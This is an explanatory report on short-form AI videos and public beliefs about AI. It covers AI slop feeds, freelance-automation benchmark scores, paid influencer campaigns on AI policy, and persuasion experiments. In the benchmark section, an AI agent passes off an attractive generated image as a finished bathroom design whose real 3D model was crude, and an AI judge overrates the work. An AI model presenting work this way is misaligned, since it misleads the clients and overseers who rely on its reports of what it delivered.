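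### Feeds full of videos made by AI

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and classified the first 500 videos the account received. It counted 294 (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality content that people generate with AI to collect views, though one of the report's headings gives the figure as one in three. When Kapwing did the same with a new YouTube account in October 2025, 104 of the first 500 Shorts were AI-generated.

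The company also examined 10,742 videos on the pages of popular TikTok hashtags in 20 categories. AI slop made up 57% of the children's videos, 35% of those on science and education and 34% of those on health, but less than 2% of fitness, music and fashion videos.

The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in videos that people make themselves, and that its reviewers' judgements were subjective. A bigger problem is that reviewers counted any video with obvious AI visuals as slop. That definition would include a history teacher's careful animation and miss any AI video that passed as real footage.

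Comparing TikTok with YouTube is risky too. Kapwing used a single account on each platform and did the two counts seven months apart, while AI video tools were spreading quickly. The Next Web suggests that YouTube's stricter enforcement explains the gap, but the 16 channel shutdowns it cites happened in January 2026, three months after Kapwing finished its YouTube count.

These counts describe a feed before the platform knows anything about the user. Someone who has used TikTok for years could see many more AI videos or almost none. A newcomer may learn about AI mainly from AI-generated cats and cartoons, which show little beyond what the technology can do with pictures.

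### A yardstick for what AI can do

The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure for judging whether clips mislead people about AI's abilities, because it uses work that people recognise. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale Labs from 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted a ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advert for a tree-care firm. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

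When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of its 240 projects. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% (99 projects), according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Better models probably explain most of the rise, but the testers also improved the set-up. They gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

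The best agent still falls short of the professional on about 59% of projects, so anyone can film a real failure or a real success. A single clip doesn't show how often either happens. Results also vary widely by model. In the November table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%, half as much as Fable 5.2. A clip of "AI" failing at a design job may show either of them, or a free chatbot from two years ago.

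Clips are also a poor guide to which other tasks AI can do. The Center for AI Safety found that, on these projects, the agents did no worse on work that took professionals longer, although people tend to assume that a machine that fails at a quick job will fail at long ones. In mid-2026, AI still could not transcribe a piece of music, but it finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

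### Demonstrations that flatter

The bathroom project in the index shows how a demonstration can mislead even when nobody edits the footage. The client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A clip of the picture alone would have made the project look successful.

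Even a capable AI judge couldn't reliably catch this kind of fake. The researchers built the judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave the model 6.3%. Spotting the fake required opening the project in design software and inspecting the shapes. Someone watching on a phone for twenty seconds has much less information than the automated judge had.

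Sellers can also choose what to show. Many of the student adverts that Literat and colleagues studied put "before" and "after" grades side by side, as if the AI tool had caused the difference. One company offered $50 to anyone whose grades didn't improve. The adverts also promised that professors would never detect the AI's writing. No short demonstration can prove this, because it depends on every detector a university might use.

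Promises of income are just as hard to check. Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost, the monkey channel, earns about $4.25 million a year, based on a typical rate of about $2 per thousand views. But YouTube pays far less per view for Shorts. At five cents per thousand, 2.07 billion views would bring in about $100,000, or nothing if the channel isn't in YouTube's payment scheme. A creator selling a course on making money with AI videos could cite Kapwing for the $4.25 million figure.

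The estimate is also for a channel that succeeded. Kapwing looked for AI channels among the 100 top trending channels in each country, so its list leaves out every AI channel that nobody watched. A clip about the monkey channel can be accurate about that one case, but viewers can learn almost nothing from it about their own chances of similar success. The headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination has the same problem.

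### Failures that stay funny

In spring 2026 TikTok was testing AI-generated summaries of its videos, and one described the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of various blueberries with different toppings". The company began to rein in the feature in May, but a joke like this stays funny after the software is fixed. So do the early AI videos of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, which people still compare with the output of new video models. But by 2026 the AI presenter of a TikTok history series, Chloe VS History, looked so natural that viewers easily mistook her for a real person.

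In October 2025, the leading AI agent failed 97% of freelance projects, so a clip of it failing was typical. Thirteen months later, the best agent would match professionals on about 40% of projects. Nobody knows how often feeds show people such old clips. The food-scare researchers could see when comments arrived under a video, but not when or to whom TikTok had shown it, so they couldn't tell whether old viewers were coming back or the platform was finding new ones.

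Some of AI's most important abilities are hard to show in a short video. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days while directing hundreds of other agents, but footage of this would mostly be scrolling text. Breakthrough science got 1% of adopter views in the Free Systems sample, although scientific progress is probably the main benefit that AI companies promise.

Mathematics is an extreme example of an AI ability that is hard to show in a short video. An AI-generated clip of a dancing panda is much easier to understand in fifteen seconds than even a major new proof, which is mostly pages of symbols that few viewers could follow.

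### What people think AI can do

When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, the systems that the Remote Labor Index tests. When a pollster asks what AI can do, people are therefore probably more likely to think of a chatbot than an agent.

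Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily correct the impression of AI that short videos give. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns how well it finds recipes, but may learn little about its other abilities or its dangers. About half of adults (49%) told Pew that they use chatbots, and 86% of those use them to search for information. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% have tried at least one of the main AI tools, up from half in late 2024.

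People are revising their estimates of AI's abilities cautiously. In Gallup's comparison of 2023 with 2026, those who stopped rating AI below people at driving or giving medical advice mostly now say it does about as well, and hardly any say it does better. Homework help was the only task on which the share who think AI outperforms people rose, from 26% to 29%.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested voters on what AI can already do. Out of 16 points, 24% scored at least 12, 61% scored 8 to 11, and 15% scored lower. The institute concluded that many people recognise what AI can do but know less about some of its negative aspects. Such tests go out of date quickly, since an answer that was right in October 2025 may be wrong now.

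People do seem to notice how fast AI is developing. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said that it was developing faster than they had expected, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 63% told Pew that it was advancing too quickly. People can feel this and still underrate what AI can do today, because they can learn from headlines and videos that it is moving fast without ever seeing it do a difficult piece of work.

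*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a representative survey of 1,503 Americans from May 2025, in which 70% said that generative AI gets things wrong at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about errors and preferred advice on how to check the results. This suggests that viewers might welcome a clip showing how to test an answer more than another compilation of AI mistakes.

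People who know that AI makes mistakes don't necessarily know its risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used 24 invented scenarios to test whether 960 Americans could recognise how AI fails and the harm that could follow. The researchers concluded that people can be good at using AI and still be unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop it. The participants came from an online panel, whose members probably know more about AI than most people. All of these surveys measured opinion at a single point in time, and they can't show how much of it came from videos.

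### What people mean by "slop"

The word "slop" also shows how people judge AI's abilities, because they use it when they notice that AI made something. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (October 2026), Li and Banks reported on 516 Reddit posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop". These dated from January 2023 to early October 2025 and came from six forums, including one for AI failures and others for YouTube and Instagram.

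The most common theme, with 305 mentions, was that the content is defective. Users complained about fused limbs, distorted faces, stories that make no sense, and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Many others objected to cruelty, such as kittens in a blender. A second theme, with 110 mentions, was anger at platforms for pushing the videos. Some people had deleted a decade of viewing history and pressed "not interested" hundreds of times but were still shown them. A third was resistance, such as boycotts and mass reporting. In the fourth, with 80 mentions, people mostly said they enjoyed the videos, sometimes guiltily.

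A forum about AI failures attracts people who collect them, so the balance of opinion on Reddit is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. TikTok viewers evidently watch a lot of slop, including a one-minute AI soap opera about a heartbroken ginger cat that has 186.5 million views.

Viewers who identify AI videos by their mistakes will mostly notice the bad ones. They take a flawless clip for human work, so it doesn't raise their estimate of what AI can do. As mistakes become rarer, people may keep judging AI by the shrinking share of its output that still contains them.

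Creators also have a reason to keep their use of AI quiet. In August 2026 the science educator Hank Green said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language, and viewers recognised a phrase that chatbots often use. According to *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026), Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research, and the backlash was fierce. Other creators began to reconsider their own use of AI. Some may give it up, but others will probably stop mentioning it, so their audiences will see even less of what AI does well.

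Li and Banks also found people redefining "slop" to defend videos they liked. Some argued that a video wasn't slop if it was funny or had taken real effort. Others rejected anything AI had made, however good it looked, and 35 mentions concerned only its origin. A complaint about slop may therefore be a judgement of quality or an objection to AI itself, and software that counts such complaints can't easily separate the two. It could also mistake praise for a complaint, as with a Reddit user who admired a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank and called it "high-quality AI Slop".

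## Who pays for videos about AI

Platforms pay creators for video views on almost any subject, but campaign groups choose the subject. Since 2025, two camps have paid for videos about AI. One fears that companies will build AI that nobody can control, and the other wants the American AI industry to grow with few new restrictions. Companies that sell AI tools may well spend more than both camps, given how many adverts Literat and colleagues found on TikTok, but those adverts promoted products rather than positions on AI policy.

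### Grants, fellowships and sponsored episodes

For about a decade, wealthy donors worried about AI mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and have only recently begun to pay for videos aimed at the general public.

The Future of Life Institute gives grants to creators through an accelerator for digital media, which started in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Its planned budget is $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists examples of what it might fund, such as a TikTok account with daily AI news or an existing education channel's short series on jobs. Since September 2026, the accelerator has given priority to videos about AI companies' "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and losing control of advanced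 AI.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays other creators to reach their audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with another YouTube channel got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators to make content about AI. Its first eight-week course, in San Francisco from January to March 2026, required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe. In Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the founder reports choosing 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. They made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 each. Most of the fellows later got funding or contracts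 from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A second course, with 14 fellows, ran from September to November. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists several who planned to work directly with safety groups, including one who would turn the Center for AI Safety's research into videos.

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp of the same name, held in Berkeley in July 2026 and partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI and extinction. Nearly 60 people lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a short video every day. The videos could be about anything, because the organisers hoped to befriend creators who might become famous and help later. Most fellows never had a hit. One of the most viewed videos, a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver with more than six million views, debunked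 exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Money from people who fear AI therefore helped to produce a popular defence of it.

The organisers told fellows that they didn't have to post about AI, and one organiser said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made this argument. The organisers had picked the fellows and their mentors, which probably did more to align the views in the videos than a rule about content would have.

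### Five thousand dollars for a TikTok

Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). In spring 2026 its marketing agency, SM4, invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to join an influencer campaign. Lorenz described the offer in WIRED. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints long passages of the report. It is a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the big technology companies.

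Agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Build American AI supplied sample lines, including one in which the creator has "just learned" that "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI" and worries that it could take jobs and collect the family's personal data. It ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The campaign began with lifestyle and family creators whose audiences lean left, and the group then wanted to add political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle accounts.

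Two mothers with Instagram followings posted gentler versions. One explained how AI keeps her organised and added that America should keep building it. Another told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. Both labelled their posts as adverts, but neither named Build American AI.

The claim about China is an opinion that many American politicians share. The words "just learned" are harder to defend, because they present a paid script as a personal discovery. Frame's rule specified a topic, and the Future of Life Institute's priorities do much the same, but Build American AI's sample lines also provided the opinion and the story of how the speaker came to hold it. Creators could presumably reword the lines, as the two mothers seem to have done.

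The press release calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", while International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* refers to major figures in the US tech industry. The second description is closer for OpenAI and Palantir, because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, gave to Leading the Future as individuals. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, gave as a company.

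The $5,000 fee is ordinary for political work. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris expected to pay between $5,000 and $15,000 for a single post. Small creators are much cheaper. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back AI safety projects, Frame's founder proposed paying 100 creators $55,000 to make about 275 videos, or $200 per video. The founder forecast 11 to 14 million views, at $3.90 to $5 per thousand. A $5,000 TikTok would need at least a million views to cost as little per view.

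But a sponsor may care more about who is speaking than about the number of views. The mostly apolitical creators did well in Chmel and colleagues' experiment, so a parenting account or a creator known for videos about romance novels is a sensible choice. One romance-novel creator joined Frame's first course.

### What the campaigners and the creators say

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defends paying creators by saying that the public knows too little about the danger of AI and gets much of its information from creators. The passages that the Tech Oversight Project reprinted don't include Build American AI's defence of its campaign. Build American AI's allies argue more broadly that safety groups hold back American progress.

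They also accuse those groups of manufacturing fear. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Industry-backed super PACs add that the regulation these groups want would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's biggest donors.

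Despite that financial link, the videos do little to help Anthropic. Spartz's "murder" video was about an Anthropic experiment, and Michaël Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. However, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

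Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomers a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" (money whose original donors stay hidden). A couple of weeks earlier, his firm had finished its own eight-week bootcamp for content creators in San Francisco. Transformer's reporter asked fellows at the Berkeley camp whether they were faking a grassroots movement. Most shrugged, and one conceded that the description was technically accurate.

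Creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for, said in a statement that he wanted to show viewers a range of opinions and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. He leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but added that he is a very optimistic person. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow born in Kenya, mostly covers AI and jobs on TikTok. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many Africans and people of African descent, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety world.

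Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects to both camps, arguing that their money has polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's current effects on civil rights.

### Who has to tell viewers about the money

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires creators to disclose payment for commercial content but exempts political messages, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A student paid by a company to praise an essay-writing app must therefore say so, but a parent paid by a campaign group to say that America must win the AI race may not have to.

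The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has authority over paid endorsements of candidates but has decided not to regulate most of them. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) describes the commission's draft rule, which requires a disclaimer if a campaign pays Instagram to show a creator's video to more people, but not if the campaign pays the creator, who then posts the video in the normal way. The commission kept that distinction in its final rule of January 2024.

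In 2006, the Federal Election Commission saw no need for bloggers to disclose payments from campaigns, because campaigns already had to report their spending. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) argues that this no longer works because campaigns pay marketing agencies, which then pay the creators. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one such agency, so the records name the agency but not the creators. The agency doesn't appear to publish the names of its influencers.

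The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had too few members to act on the petition. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, quoted a campaign finance specialist who expected that anyone seeking new guidance during the 2026 midterms would hear "only crickets" until the FEC regained a quorum. Two California Democrats, Representative Mark Takano and Senator Adam Schiff, introduced disclosure bills in June and July 2026. Schiff's bill had not received a vote by August, according to *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026).

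A few states have their own rules. Austin counts two, California and Texas, while the New York Times counts four and notes that they cover only state and local races. California has required disclosure since 2023 but had to go to court to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* that the state introduced fines of $5,000 a post in September 2026. The law applies only when a campaign committee pays for a post that supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure. A video that warns about China or human extinction without mentioning an election would almost certainly not be covered, whoever paid for it.

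TikTok goes further and bans paid political content, including posts that campaigns pay creators to make. The ban can make payments harder to see. Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid the influencer Sander Jennings $22,000, and Jennings said they agreed to disclose this in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. In seven cases involving Porter's influencers, the New York Times found the disclosure only in a section of comments that TikTok had hidden as potentially offensive. A creator who clearly labels a paid political video risks losing it, so the ban discourages disclosure unless TikTok can also find unlabelled videos. It's less clear whether TikTok would treat a general video about AI and China as political.

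The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support, which is stricter than what federal law seems to require of a campaign group. Nobody seems to have checked how many creators do so in a way that viewers would notice. The word "ad" alone doesn't identify the funder, and someone who saw it on the two mothers' posts might have guessed that a chatbot company had paid.

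### Minutes of attention per dollar

Funders would like to know which videos are worth paying for. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a measure for safety donors that starts with the time people spend watching and adjusts it for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. Qa rates the audience, with 1 for a random person in the world and higher scores for people with more influence. Qf rates how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm rates, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say.

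80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, made a long YouTube video dramatising *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. The charity reports 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes) of viewing, so the average view lasted about nine and a half minutes. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, which gives 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment.

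Suppose, for illustration, that a funder sets Qa at 2, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 0.8. Their product is 0.8, which lowers the score to 420. A funder who considered the scenario misleading might set Qm at −0.5 instead, giving the same video a score of about −260. Both calculations are correct, because the formula measures how much a video is worth to a particular funder. It has no term for whether viewers believed any of the video.

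Abramovitch estimates that good AI safety channels on YouTube produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote a video buys about eight ordinary viewer-minutes per dollar. Some of that advantage comes from the quality scores. Miles's channel had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Abramovitch gave its audience a score of 12, partly because several people credited Miles with their choice of career, and multiplying by that score alone would raise the figure to 379.

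Short-form videos scored poorly. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and creators who already earned money from their work scored best. But Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, replied that Abramovitch had used the wrong inputs and that the TikTok account should score 389, not 18. Abramovitch had put the cost at $24,000, but Trazzi had received $8,000, and correcting that triples the score to 54. The rest of the increase comes from viewing time, which must have been about seven times the original estimate.

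If Trazzi is right, the account would beat most of the long-form channels. However, most of Trazzi's recent TikToks are clips from other people's interviews, and the $8,000 paid for cutting and posting the clips, while somebody else had paid for the interviews. Trazzi also thinks the estimates overrate podcasts, because Abramovitch assumed that viewers watch a third of each video, while viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcast episodes watched 12% on average.

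A larger disagreement is over whether minutes are the right unit. Abramovitch defends them by asking when anyone last acted because of a video less than a minute long. Michael Dickens, commenting on Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), suspects that the hundredth minute matters far less to a viewer than the first. Chmel and colleagues' results give Dickens some support, since a few political videos had as much effect as dozens in their study. A funder who pays by the minute also rewards holding people's attention, roughly as TikTok's software does.

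Trazzi prefers to count what viewers do. A video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, made solely to get viewers to write to their representatives about AI, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. That is at least one email for every 40 views, although some people may have sent several. ControlAI, which built the email tool, also worked with the animation channel Rational Animations on a video that had 1.4 million views. From talking to both organisations, Trazzi believes that video produced many fewer emails. It may be the same collaboration that later reached 1.6 million views. If so, ControlAI's most impressive audience figure would be a poor guide to what it got for its money.

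### A hit and its successor

80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the *AI 2027* video. The organization's second long video, about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had a similar budget and much the same team.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
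| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The second video held people's attention better but cost almost four times as much per hour watched, because YouTube brought it fewer viewers. It had also been out for three months less, though by then both videos were getting few new views. A donor who funds the next video is unlikely to pay as little as about eleven cents per hour watched. The subject's popularity may explain part of the gap, since the BBC World Service and other YouTubers also had unusual success with *AI 2027*.

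Even the cost of a single video depends on who calculates it. For the *AI 2027* video, Abramovitch used $126,000, based on a lower value for staff time than the one 80,000 Hours later used. That cost would raise the video's score from 525 minutes per dollar to 667.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that it knows little beyond the viewing figures. It guesses that an hour spent watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so eleven cents could buy the equivalent of anywhere from 20 minutes of reading to 12 seconds. It writes that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". It wants viewers to act on what they learn but hasn't decided what they should do.

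Safety groups nevertheless use such figures to raise money. Mox, a San Francisco workspace that Manifund runs, promises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its pitch *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* and calls this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". The industry's campaigns don't seem to have published similar estimates, so outsiders can't tell what a $5,000 TikTok about China achieved, or even how many people watched one to the end.

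## What has been measured about beliefs on AI

Several teams have tested whether messages about AI change what people think, using headlines, articles, a book talk and news videos. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to watch either ordinary clips about AI from TikTok, Reels or Shorts or something else, and then compared the groups. The closest study, *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025), used short videos to improve adults' understanding of AI, which few clips in a feed are made to do.

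The missing experiment, a test of how short AI clips affect beliefs, would not be hard to run. Incerti and colleagues drew 100 real clips about China for their copy of TikTok, with popular clips more likely to be selected, and another team could do the same with clips about AI. For now, estimates of an AI clip's effect have to rely on tests of other kinds of message.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

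Critics often argue that campaigns about human extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

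Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of introduction, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

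The table gives the change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

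Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would probably look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two changes in the top row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The −0.42, the only figure that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe without making them worry less about present harms. They raised beliefs about catastrophe by about 6 to 7% of the length of a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question, the effect was only about 3% and not statistically significant after correction.

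Participants in June still thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms or bring benefits. Oddly, they expected a catastrophe to have about as much impact as the present harms. Some may not have imagined the end of humanity in any detail, or may have rated every serious outcome near the top of the scale.

The experiment addresses only part of the critics' complaint. Merve Hickok, for example, objects to the effect of campaign money on the whole field of AI policy. A survey of readers can't show whether extinction warnings take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on civil rights.

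### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience members answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50% to 70%.

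The median estimate's move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range overstates how much the audience changed its mind. People chose from seven ranges, so the median can move up a range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% gave the same estimate both times, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

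The study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard version also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. Soares gave the talk and was one of the paper's two authors.

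The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran an earlier test with 500 American and Dutch participants. Each group of 50 saw a different news article or video about AI and extinction. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It rose more after videos than after articles, but these contained different material, so video itself may not be more persuasive. One reader thought a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking did especially well because of his reputation.

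A single news item and an hour-long event produced nearly the same average rise, between six and seven points. Some of the rise may come from the method, because people who have just seen a warning can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Neither study had a control group to show how much this mattered.

### Human-like words

Critics of AI journalism often complain that verbs such as "think" and "decide" mislead people about what the software is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on American participants between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They kept the 815 responses from people who passed a reading test.

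Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The team measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blame when AI causes harm, whether they expect humans to lose control and whether they would prefer a human doctor. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

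Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. But the results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, a central theme of such warnings. The group was small, and the questions about control differed before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

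If these results apply to video, what a clip reports probably matters more than whether its narrator makes the software sound human. A vivid word can increase a video's reach without changing its effect per view, as may have happened when Drew Spartz put "murder" in a title. But the experiment tested calm prose in a single session, so hearing such language every day for a year could still have an effect.

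Definitions of AI may change people's beliefs about it more than the verbs used to describe it. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed during the test. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to see it as conscious.

### Energy use and support for rules

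*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that measured beliefs about AI and support for rules in the same people. The researchers assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about how AI could save energy, one about how much energy it uses, or nothing. Some texts came from a scientist and some from a journalist.

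The researchers asked whether AI would be good or bad for the environment, on a scale from −100 (bad) to 100 (good). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. On a similar scale, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, less than a fifth as much as it changed the belief.

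The negative text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and less inclined to use AI in future. The positive text did not make them more optimistic or more inclined to use it. It did make people more interested in buying AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, and the negative text did not significantly reduce that interest. A frightening clip about data centres might therefore lower someone's opinion of AI as a whole without changing what they buy.

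The message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. This is compatible with the finding by Chmel and colleagues that trusted creators persuade people, because participants encountered the scientist only once, in a survey, and had not followed them for months.

People who read either text rated their own knowledge of the subject four or five points lower, on a 100-point scale, than people who read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suspect this is because participants had not previously had to reconcile AI's energy savings with its energy use. In a registered trial, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, some of the 1,400 American participants are due to receive information about local effects such as water shortages, which are closer to what popular clips about data centres describe.

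### Concern jumped in 2023 and has barely moved since

Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the results.

| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
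| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

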